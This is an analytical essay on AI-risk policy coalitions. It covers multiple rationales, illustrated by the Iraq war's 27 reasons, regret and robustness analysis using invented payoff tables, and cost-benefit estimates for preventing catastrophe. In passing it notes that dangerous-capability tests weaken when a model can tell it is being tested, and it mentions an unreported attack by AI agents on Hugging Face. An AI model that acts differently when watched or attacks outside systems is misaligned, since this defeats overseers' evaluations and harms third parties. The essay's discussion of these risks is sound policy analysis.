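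Baron tested the idea on 171 people, who answered an online questionnaire shortly after the 2004 US election. Each compared 36 pairs of imaginary candidates. One candidate in each pair took a conservative position on a moral issue, such as abortion, and a liberal position on another issue, such as taxes. The other candidate did the reverse. Participants said which candidate they preferred overall and which they preferred on each issue. Because every issue came up six times, Baron could check whether a person's opinion of a tax policy changed depending on the moral issue it was paired with.

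For each one-point change in a person's view of the moral issue, their rating of the other issue moved 0.094 points in the same direction on a five-point scale. The reverse effect was only 0.011 points and of borderline significance. Fewer than 6% of judgements switched sides, but when people strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the switches helped that candidate. Participants said only a third of the time that the two issues pulled in different directions. This is weaker evidence of overkill than it may seem, because a person who opposes abortion and favours higher taxes on the rich would honestly see no conflict.

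People also varied widely, with a quarter reporting conflict in 7% of cases or fewer and another quarter in 56% or more. Belief overkill is therefore a reason to look closely at a particular advocate, but it is weak grounds for assuming that everyone with several arguments is rationalising. People can also have good reasons for holding related beliefs together. The AI researchers in Field's survey fell into two camps, but someone who thinks advanced AI is far away has a sound reason to think the risks are overstated too.

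Many reasons for one policy can be a warning sign even when the person giving them is sincere. In *How Statesmen Think*, Jervis observes that people often produce more arguments for a conclusion than they need to reach it. They may believe every argument and still not know which one persuaded them. Self-interest can also influence people without their knowing it. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, gives the example of a billionaire who has studied the arguments about taxation and become convinced that income tax is theft.

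Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* explains why a list of a policy's effects should look odd if it includes no drawbacks. In a passage that Schubert quotes, Yudkowsky says that strong evidence on a question of simple fact, such as whether life arose by natural selection, should all point the same way, because the facts are one way or the other. But when an action has many consequences, there is no reason for all of them to be good. A person who can't name any drawback of incident reporting has probably stopped looking for one. A policy can have real drawbacks and still be clearly worthwhile.

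### The 27 rationales for the Iraq war

The 2003 US invasion of Iraq is a famous example of a policy defended with many reasons. Devon Largio, an undergraduate at the University of Illinois, examined about 1,500 statements and news stories from three periods between September 2001 and October 2002, when Congress authorised the use of force. The speakers included President Bush, six officials and advisers, and four senators, according to the university News Bureau's *Bush administration has used 27 rationales for war in Iraq, study says*. Largio counted 27 rationales, 23 of which came from the administration.

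Five reasons given for the Iraq war were prominent throughout: the war on terror, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the lack of weapons inspections, the removal of Saddam Hussein's regime, and the claim that Hussein was evil. Less prominent reasons included unfinished business, a commitment to children, and the judgement of history.

Largio's count of 27 rationales is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Largio didn't compare this war with others, and the same method might find just as many rationales for a war that few people regret. The total also depends on how finely the list is divided, since it has separate entries for "disarmament" and for preventing the spread of weapons. It combines rationales from a dozen speakers and several news sources, so possibly no one believed all 27. The count also doesn't show that the administration dropped each reason as it failed. Of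 the 16 rationales that appeared before the last period, 13 came up again later, according to the extracts from the thesis in AG Friedensforschung's *Begründungen für den Irakkrieg*. The study ends five months before the invasion, so it doesn't cover how the case changed once no weapons turned up.

The links between the rationales for invading Iraq are more revealing than their number. Disarmament, the spread of weapons, the lack of inspections and the threat from Iraq all depended on the belief that Iraq had prohibited weapons or was building them. When that belief proved false, several of the most prominent reasons failed together. Other reasons still held, since Hussein was a brutal dictator and the invasion did remove him. The removal test then requires judging whether those reasons alone would have justified a war, which can't be done by counting them.

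In *Multiple rationales*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), argued that a decision to go to war should rest on one sufficient reason, with any others as a bonus. He turned against the Iraq war when the weapons case began to look weak in late 2002 and early 2003, and held that anyone with a different case should have started from the beginning. He also pointed out that the reasons required different kinds of war, since finding and destroying weapons implied a quick invasion and an early exit, which would not build a democracy.

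Quiggin's readers disagreed about the rule. Glenn Bridgman replied that several reasons could justify a war together even if none was enough alone, and that the real fault was moving from one reason to the next. Kevin Donoghue compared the case to a criminal trial, in which prosecutors can bring any number of charges but must prove each one separately. He added that someone who simply weighs expected costs and benefits would have no problem with multiple reasons. Benefits do add up that way, but Quiggin's rule makes more sense as a safeguard for drastic and irreversible decisions, where a government that has already made up its mind can always find another small benefit to add. The rule would be too strict for a reporting law that a legislature could amend the following year.

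A reader who signed as Jack suggested another test: a reason can't be the whole explanation if it applies equally to countries that nobody proposes to invade. Many countries had weapons of mass destruction, so that reason alone couldn't explain the invasion of Iraq. Stieb (2023) describes historians and political scientists as still divided, after two decades of scholarship, over which reasons drove the decision, with one school emphasising security and another emphasising the preservation of American dominance.

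### How audiences respond to long lists

Sinick defends many weak arguments as a way for a fair-minded person to decide what to believe, but when the aim is to persuade an audience, a weak argument can make a strong one less convincing. Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), ran four experiments in which people read arguments for a project and then rated the project from 1 to 5. Some saw one strong argument, and others saw the same argument after three or four weaker ones.

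| Topic | People | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | Not tested |
| Rerouting a railway | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | Not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | Not tested |
| Annual health check | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

The extra arguments helped in the first experiment and hurt in the second. Obermaier and Koch suspected that the supposedly weak arguments for the cultural centre, such as mending broken terrace tiles, had not seemed very weak to readers, who rated them near the middle of the scale. The health-check experiment tested this explanation. Adding moderate arguments, such as savings for the health system, raised support by about half a point, while adding very weak ones, such as a free video about cholesterol, lowered it by almost as much.

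The groups were small, with roughly 35 to 60 people each, and the last two experiments relied heavily on students. The weak arguments always came first. The topics were unfamiliar to the participants and mattered little to them, so people with firm opinions about AI might react differently.

The effect of adding reasons also depends on how carefully people read them. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which undergraduates read an editorial for a campus policy with either three or nine arguments. Students with little stake in the policy found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with a larger stake read more carefully, and found nine more persuasive if the arguments were strong but less persuasive if they were weak. A long list of mediocre reasons may therefore win over the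 general public but put off the officials who have to write the law.

Catapano's own experiments, with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, suggest that people can give too many arguments, even good ones. In the first, 369 people saw a social media post that gave three or nine reasons to try a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the writer knew more but was also more biased. They rated the coffee slightly higher but were no keener to try it. In two further experiments, with 374 and 969 people, ten favourable restaurant reviews by the same person did no better than one. But posting ten reviews of one restaurant is strange, and 84% of participants in the last experiment expected a reviewer to post only one. These results may not apply to a policy paper, where readers expect several arguments.

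Audiences can have good grounds for reacting this way. Hahn and colleagues used probability theory to explain how faint praise can lower a reader's opinion of the person praised. If a referee writes only that James is punctual, the reader infers that the referee had nothing better to report. The online post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* applies a similar idea to AI risk. Its author believes that people judge a case by the average quality of its arguments, partly because a bad argument suggests that the speaker has poor judgement or will say anything to persuade. The author worries that turning concern about AI into a mass movement would lower that average, even if the best arguments stayed as good. The post offers no data, but one commenter wrote that when he gave all his reasons for forecasting rapid AI progress, people were less convinced than he thought they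 would have been by the best two alone.

Averaging the strength of arguments is sensible when judging a speaker but works poorly for a policy, because the arguments for a policy can come from different people. A weak argument from a consumer group is no evidence that a security official has reasoned badly, even if both have signed the same letter.

### Giving reasons one does not hold

An advocate may be tempted to use whichever reason suits the audience, including reasons the advocate doesn't believe. If one of those reasons fails and the advocate keeps supporting the policy anyway, listeners learn that it was never the real reason, and they may discount the advocate's next argument even if it is sincere. Some critics already complain that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, and they would be especially quick to notice anyone who raised those harms only as a tactic.

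Other people can be harmed too. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, reviews the Chilcot Report, the official British inquiry into the Iraq war. The report showed that American and British leaders had exaggerated their case to the public and pushed their intelligence agencies to publish supporting reports, which discredited intelligence in the public's eyes. Jervis thinks the leaders really feared Iraq and misled people mainly about how soon the danger might arrive. Someone who privately expects an AI disaster in twenty years but tells legislators to expect it in two would be misleading them in the same way.

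Jervis also doubts the "comforting thought" that only bad policies need this kind of behaviour. He suggests that if weapons had turned up in Iraq, few people would have cared that the government had overstated its evidence. Advocates who take this as a reason to exaggerate have to be right about the policy, because their audience has lost its chance to catch a mistake.

Speaking to an audience's own concerns is different. Obermaier and Koch recommend it, and give the example of persuading someone to stop smoking. Lung cancer is the stronger argument for most people, but a young person looking for a partner may care more about bad breath. Both arguments are true, so choosing between them doesn't deceive anyone.

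By the same standard, a researcher who mainly fears loss of control can tell a consumer group that incident reports would help regulators find faulty products, if the researcher believes it. The researcher would be dishonest to claim to support the law because of faulty products, or to present them as enough to justify it while privately thinking that existing rules already deal with them. A useful check is whether the argument would still persuade the group if its members knew the researcher's main reason. Coalitions can stay honest more easily by letting the consumer lawyer talk about fraud and the security official about cyberattacks, although the two may then contradict each other in public.

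## Testing a policy against rival views of AI risk

A policy can have several independent reasons behind it and still suit only one view of AI risk. Supporters can check for this by taking each rival view in turn and asking what the policy would be worth if that view were right.

### Four choices and three views

Suppose a government can require incident reports, require a licence to train very large models, ban such training, or do nothing. The invented figures below show the net benefit of each choice under three views: that AI progress stalls, that misuse is the main danger, and that loss of control is the main danger. The units are arbitrary, and doing nothing counts as zero under every view.

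| Choice | Progress stalls | Misuse is the main danger | Loss of control is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Licensing | −4 | +5 | +15 |
| Ban | −20 | 0 | +60 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ban is worth fifteen times as much as reporting if loss of control is the real danger, but if progress stalls, it gives up useful products to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

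A *robust policy* is judged better than doing nothing under every view considered. Reporting is the only robust policy in the table, so people who hold any of the three views could vote for it. But a robust policy can still be much worse than the best one. *Regret* measures how much worse a policy is than the best available choice, given how the world really is. If loss of control is the main danger, the best choice is the ban, which is worth 60. Reporting is worth 4, so the regret from choosing it is 56.

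The next table gives each choice's regret under the three views, in the same order as before. It also gives expected values for an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist thinks there is a 60% chance that progress stalls, a 30% chance that misuse is the main danger and a 10% chance that loss of control is. The pessimist puts these chances at 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Choice | Regret under each view | Maximum regret | Expected value for the optimist | Expected value for the pessimist |
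|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0, 2, 56 | 56 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Licensing | 5, 0, 45 | 45 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Ban | 21, 5, 0 | 21 | −6 | 18 |
| Nothing | 1, 5, 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting's maximum regret is nearly as high as that of doing nothing, and the ban's is the lowest of the four options. Policy papers use "regret" differently. They tend to call a mild measure "low-regret" or "no-regret" if it does little harm, or is still beneficial, when the feared risk proves small. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), for example, ends with several "no-regret steps". A government that takes only such steps could still regret it a great deal if the danger is large.

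Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret doesn't require any probabilities. This is convenient, but it is also the method's main fault, because the method would favour the ban here even if the chance of losing control were one in a million. The choice can also depend on a single guess. If the ban were worth less than 36 in the last column, instead of 60, licensing would have the smallest maximum regret.

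When the two people compare expected values, which take probabilities into account, they reach different answers. The optimist prefers reporting and thinks a ban would do harm, while the pessimist prefers the ban by a wide margin. Both think reporting is better than nothing, so they could sign the same letter supporting it, but the pessimist will think reporting is far too little.

People also dispute the entries in the table. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe, because they think research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Someone who agrees with them might fear loss of control as much as the pessimist does and still give the ban far less than 60.

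### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for disputes like this one. It is meant for *deep uncertainty*, which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines as when the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to consequences.

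Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail, rather than choosing a plan to suit a forecast, as ordinary analysis does. Decision makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail. Finally, the decision makers consider which changes would protect the plan and whether they are worth making. They may repeat the process with a revised plan.

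A water agency in Southern California used the method to check its 2005 plan, which relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. In about 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Only a combination of three of the six uncertain factors caused these high costs: at least 10% less rain, less of that rain soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. If the agency took the same first steps but reviewed the plan every five years and corrected it when needed, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. The agency also chose to add more recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build support for the plan even among local people who doubted climate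 change.

Their other example shows how much can depend on an assumption nobody is discussing. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would later pay to property owners without insurance. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption about those payments, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

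RAND uses "robust" slightly differently, to mean that a plan does well across a wide range of futures. A robust plan can occasionally fail, as the water agency's final plan still did in 25 futures, but it has to do more than beat inaction.

Several writers want to apply the method to AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that would work in nearly all of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments as one way to decide which emergency capabilities to build. The difficulty is building a good enough model. Hydrologists know roughly how rain fills an aquifer, but nobody knows as much about how a licensing law changes the chance of losing control of an AI system. Running a poor model thousands of times would mostly show what follows from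 its builder's guesses.

### Three attempts to find robust AI policies

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, came closest to a real test. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members each judged more than forty policy options for Europe, drawn largely from the centre's earlier research. They considered five futures:

- Plateau, in which progress slows.
- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate.
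- Arms Race, in which the US and China compete.
- Diplomacy, in which an accident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads countries to cooperate.
- Takeoff, in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

The evaluators scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also noted the futures in which it would be especially useful or might backfire. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the five futures, giving extra weight to those the evaluators felt confident about or put in their personal top ten. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular future, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial, though it could still make the list.

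The final twenty policies include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and creating a "CERN for AI", a publicly governed laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. CFG explains how well each would work in the different futures. It expects partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan to be essential in an arms race but only moderately useful in a takeoff, because events would move too fast for diplomacy.

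CFG compared its options across rival futures using the opinions of seven colleagues. It acknowledges that it relied on expert judgement instead of modelling, and that the scoring ignored how the options depend on one another. The second limitation is more serious, because an option that helps only if a government also adopts several others is not robust by itself. CFG also warns governments not to pick and choose, because the options work as a system and partial adoption may not bring partial results.

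The second exercise began as a response to a letter. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, which could mean slowing it down. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, replied in August with 23 recommendations for preparing for AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. It set five criteria for any such measure:

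- It should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

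In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise their recommendations for a wider audience. They write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing AI outweigh the downsides, so they looked for measures that don't require an answer yet. These include incident reporting, more electricity for data centres, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models.

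The Institute for Progress argues that all 23 measures meet its criteria, without a scoring exercise like CFG's. The argument is strong for some measures, such as better-staffed agencies, which would help with many AI risks even if AI never automates research. It is weaker for technology that lets countries verify how others use their AI chips. The main purpose of that technology is to make international limits possible, so if nobody ever wants such limits, the best defence of it is that it was cheap. The list also includes tighter export controls on chips, though the case for them may be less clear-cut than many people think.

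A larger problem is that the criteria test whether a measure would still be worth having if the risk proved small, but not whether the 23 measures together would be enough if it proved large.

In an April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that AI might transform society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that suitable institutions take years to build. Their proposals include reporting rules, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at AI companies, and hiring more experts than current laws require.

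Winter and Bullock argue that a well-prepared government would help in many futures, using the examples of two people who want very different things. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over AI development in a huge national security project. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid that kind of centralisation by developing defensive technologies. A well-prepared government would run Aschenbrenner's project better, and would also have alternatives to it, which should please Buterin. The argument is reasonable, but two examples are not much of a test, and both assume AI becomes extremely powerful. Winter and Bullock concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if progress stopped short of that.

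They are more careful about the risk that governments will abuse new powers. They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, even though such powers would help in a crisis. They answer the worry that better-equipped agencies will look for excuses to regulate by saying that elected politicians should supervise those agencies. That seems less reassuring, since the politicians may be the ones who want to misuse them.

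### The risk level at which a policy pays

Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. When the main disagreement is about how likely a disaster is, the answer can be a single number, the policy's *break-even probability*. This is the probability of disaster above which the policy is worth adopting.

People might agree that there is a 30% chance that misuse is the main danger, but disagree about how to divide the other 70% between loss of control and stalled progress. With the numbers in the invented table, licensing is then better than doing nothing if the chance of loss of control is above about 7%, and the ban is better than doing nothing if it is above 17.5%. Reporting is always better than doing nothing.

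The best policy depends on the chance of loss of control. Reporting is best up to about 18%, licensing from there to about 21%, and the ban above that. Someone who puts the chance at 18% should therefore prefer a ban to nothing, and reporting to a ban.

Suppose a policy costs *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that would do damage *L*. The policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is higher than *C*/(*rL*). For example, a programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster breaks even at a probability of 10%. If it removes 10% of the risk, it breaks even at 1%. How well a policy works therefore matters as much as how likely the disaster is, although people argue far more about the probability.

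Winter and Bullock pay too little attention to how much difference a programme would make. They say governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, and that a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. But a measure with a 5% chance of working is worth funding only if its benefits, when it works, are at least twenty times its cost. A $100 billion programme would have to bring $2 trillion in benefits. The importance of AI doesn't guarantee benefits that large, because the programme may make little difference.

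### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and catastrophe

Some people who worry about human extinction are longtermists, who especially want humanity's long-term future to go well. They argue, among other things, that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Many people reject this premise, but Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

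One calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, they imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

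Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that they would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A disaster that kills 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9. Among 330 million Americans, a 0.1-point cut therefore saves about 181,500 lives on average.
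2. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between about $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit may come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

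If they are right, spending to prevent catastrophe is justified for selfish reasons as well as longtermist ones, so the case for it does not depend much on longtermism. But both arguments assume that the risk is real and that the measures would reduce it. With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 3% of the decade's total risk. If the total risk is only a tenth of what Ord's estimates imply, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even.

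Shulman and Thornley support their claim that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit the present evidence. They say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, but they don't demonstrate it. They also call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The argument supports spending on vaccines and disease detection much more directly than any particular AI law.

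Another objection is political: cost-benefit analysis may persuade the civil servants who have to apply it, but it fails to move many voters. Shulman and Thornley can reply that they are proposing a standard for what governments should fund, and that anyone can still campaign for it in more stirring terms. They also think longtermists are free to persuade the public to pay for extra measures, such as refuges to help civilisation recover from a disaster.

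Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The main version makes these assumptions:

- The risk is 1%, and it arrives in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
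- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was worth spending at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, and the best amount was zero in 33%.

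In Jones's model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. With the other inputs unchanged, Jones's approximate formula gives a break-even risk of about a third of 1%. A person who thinks the risk is 0.5% and one who thinks it is 2% should therefore both want to spend something, but the optimal amount is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% and 23.2% at 2%. If spending is only one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the optimal amount at a risk of 1% is zero.

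Effectiveness is the weakest part of the model, because Jones had no evidence to measure it with. The simulations treat every value in a wide range as equally likely, so the 8.1% average partly depends on where he set the ends of the range. He told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is. 8.1% of GDP is about $6,900 a year for each American, while Shulman and Thornley's budget for AI comes to about $3. Safety researchers probably couldn't put the larger sum to good use soon.

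Jones's model also can't be used to decide whether a government should license or ban AI, because it assumes that companies will keep developing AI. In an earlier paper on that choice, he found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. A person who accepted both results might support heavy spending on safety and oppose a ban.

### Does the test favour weak measures?

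A test that requires a gain under every view will usually select mild measures, because stronger ones lose too much if the danger proves small. This is a problem if the danger is great. In the invented table, reporting delivers only 4 of the 60 units available when loss of control is the main danger.

People who want an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, argue that the AI laws legislatures actually pass offer too little protection. Most leading companies already publish safety frameworks, they say, so a law requiring them changes little, and a company may abandon its framework when following it becomes inconvenient. Tests for dangerous abilities are less useful if a model can tell that it is being tested. Incident reporting relies on luck, because there may be no incident that anyone notices before a disaster. Some measures would also have to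 be burdensome to work. For example, security rules strict enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model would be a heavy burden on any company.

Weak laws may also have political drawbacks. Campaigners may spend time on them that could go to stronger laws, and legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem. But supporting a weak law often takes little time. If a reporting bill has no stronger rival, a group that wants a ban can endorse it in a single statement and go back to its main campaign. That is why many people who think weak laws can't prevent extinction still support them, much as the pessimist in the table prefers reporting to nothing.

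Defenders of mild measures reply that these laws provide information. Test results, incident reports and whistleblowers may reveal a danger in time to act on it. How often this happens depends on the details of the law. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Mild measures can also have *option value*, meaning they make it possible to choose a stronger policy later. The invented table ignores this. Suppose that if loss of control is the real danger, reporting has a 50% chance of giving a clear warning early enough to lead to a ban still worth the full 60. Reporting's expected value for the pessimist then rises from 2.8 to 14, close to the 18 for an immediate ban. The two would be equal if that chance were about 68%. The pessimist's choice therefore depends on how likely a warning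 is and whether governments would act on it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are useful in many scenarios, but warns that many of them may not be ready in time if AI reaches human level as soon as some company leaders expect. Pessimists most need early warning to work, but they often expect AI to advance too fast for it.

Another reply is that weak laws make strong ones easier to introduce. A government can't enforce a ban without knowing who is able to train large models, so it would need some way to monitor developers or their chips, which a weaker law could set up. This practical argument is stronger than the psychological one, that people who accept a small rule will later accept a bigger one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" effect in 1983 and found mixed results, including some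 in the opposite direction. Some weak regulations were followed by strong ones and others weren't. Even when a strong regulation did follow, a change in public opinion may have produced both it and the weak one.

Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should support capacity-building now and keep campaigning for those rules, because a treaty against developing the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future. This is a good reason to vote for a mild law. But it doesn't settle how campaigners should divide their limited time, because a small chance of winning something very valuable can be worth more than a good chance of winning something minor.

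A better response is to relax the test. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends two criteria for choosing what to prepare: value in many possible futures, and low-cost protection against the most severe ones. The second can justify a measure that will probably never be needed. An emergency plan for shutting down a dangerous system might be worth −1 if progress stalls, 0 if the main danger is misuse and +30 if the main danger is loss of control. The plan would fail the robustness test because of the small loss in the first case. But its expected value would be 2.4 for the optimist and 11.7 for the pessimist, so both should prefer it to incident reporting, which passes the test.

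## Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on why

The optimist and the pessimist in the invented example could both vote for incident reporting while expecting different futures. Lawyers and political philosophers have long studied this kind of agreement, mostly in connection with courts and constitutions, and they disagree about how much it is worth.

### Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements

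In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked how people who disagree about basic values can share a legal system. His answer was the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a decision but not on the principle behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think humans have duties to nature, others think ecosystems need those species, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

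Judges who agree in this way still give reasons, but narrow ones, such as that a case resembles an earlier one. They leave out the general theory of right and wrong that would explain why the resemblance matters. Often they have no such theory, or would disagree with each other if they had one.

Judges have practical reasons for this. They must decide many cases quickly and keep working with the same colleagues, and they show respect by not attacking each other's deepest convictions when a case doesn't require it. Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer, who said the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments. There were good arguments in opposite directions, and Breyer said that anyone who ranks all crimes by the punishment they deserve will find that their friends rank them differently.

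*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes the method as moving to something more particular whenever people disagree about an abstraction. Legislators often do the opposite, agreeing on an abstract word and leaving the particular cases open. Many large regulatory agencies exist because legislators could agree that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave "a margin of safety". People who had no part in the agreement then have to decide what those words require. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) treats both kinds of agreement as necessary, since people need to agree on abstractions such as free speech to write a constitution and on particular practices to live under it.

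An AI law can contain both kinds. Supporters of a bill that requires developers to report any theft of a model's weights within 72 hours know fairly well what they have agreed to, but if the bill also requires developers to take "reasonable care", its supporters have mostly postponed their argument about what that care involves.

Sunstein concedes that incompletely theorized agreements have "obvious disadvantages". Courts sometimes need abstract theory, and it has a large and proper role in democratic politics, so his defence fits judges better than legislators. He recommends respecting other people's convictions, but not those that are invidious or plainly confused. Members of a court or legislature may also manoeuvre to get their own rationale written into a decision, a problem he notes but leaves to others. Agreement does not prove that a decision is right, since three people can reach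 the same bad decision through three different mistakes.

### Moral support and convenience

The philosopher John Rawls asked how a just society could remain stable when its members hold different religions and philosophies. He proposed an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens accept the same basic principles of justice and each finds moral support for them in their own religion or philosophy. Sunstein contrasts this with his own idea, which mainly concerns people who disagree about abstractions but can agree on particulars. Rawls was mainly interested in the reverse case.

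Rawls applied the idea of an overlapping consensus to constitutions and basic questions of justice, so a coalition behind an AI bill is not one in his sense. Its members can still each support the bill on moral grounds of their own, which is the feature he cared about most. In a *modus vivendi*, by contrast, each party keeps to the agreement only while its interests and the balance of power favor doing so.

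An incompletely theorized agreement can be of either sort. A consumer lawyer may support incident reporting because it protects people from faulty products, while an AI company supports it because it fears a stricter law. Their signatures on a letter look the same. But if the stricter bill dies, the company has no reason left to support the milder one, and the lawyer's reason hasn't changed. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do with enough power to get its own way. (The difference matters more when an agreement has to last for decades.)

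### Must everyone share the same reasons?

Philosophers who write about *public reason* ask when a government may force people to obey a law they didn't choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a general principle most of them could accept, that a law that forces people to do something is justified if and only if everyone in the society has a sufficient reason to support it. A person has a sufficient reason if some considerations favour the law and nothing the person has reason to believe defeats them. These philosophers mainly disagree about whether that reason may differ from person to person. *Consensus* theorists, such as Jonathan Quong, think it must be one everyone can share. *Convergence* theorists, such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, allow each person a different one. They compare this to trade. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and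 another has bananas and wants apples, both have good reason to swap, even if neither understands the other's tastes.

Suppose a religious citizen supports an incident-reporting law because their faith forbids people to hand moral judgement to machines. A convergence theorist would say this reason can help justify the law, provided other people can see that it is a reason by that citizen's own standards. A consensus theorist would want a reason open to everyone, such as public safety. Critics of the consensus view object that it is unfair to religious citizens and leaves too few reasons to settle many important questions. *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier 2010) defends convergence. Consensus theorists can reply that people can more easily see that a law is justified to everyone when the justification is the same for everyone.

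Both views set a much higher standard than a coalition does. They require every member of the public to have a sufficient reason to support the measure, at least if we imagine those members as better informed and more rational than they are. If small software firms have an undefeated objection to a reporting law, the law fails on either view, even if many other groups support it for their own reasons.

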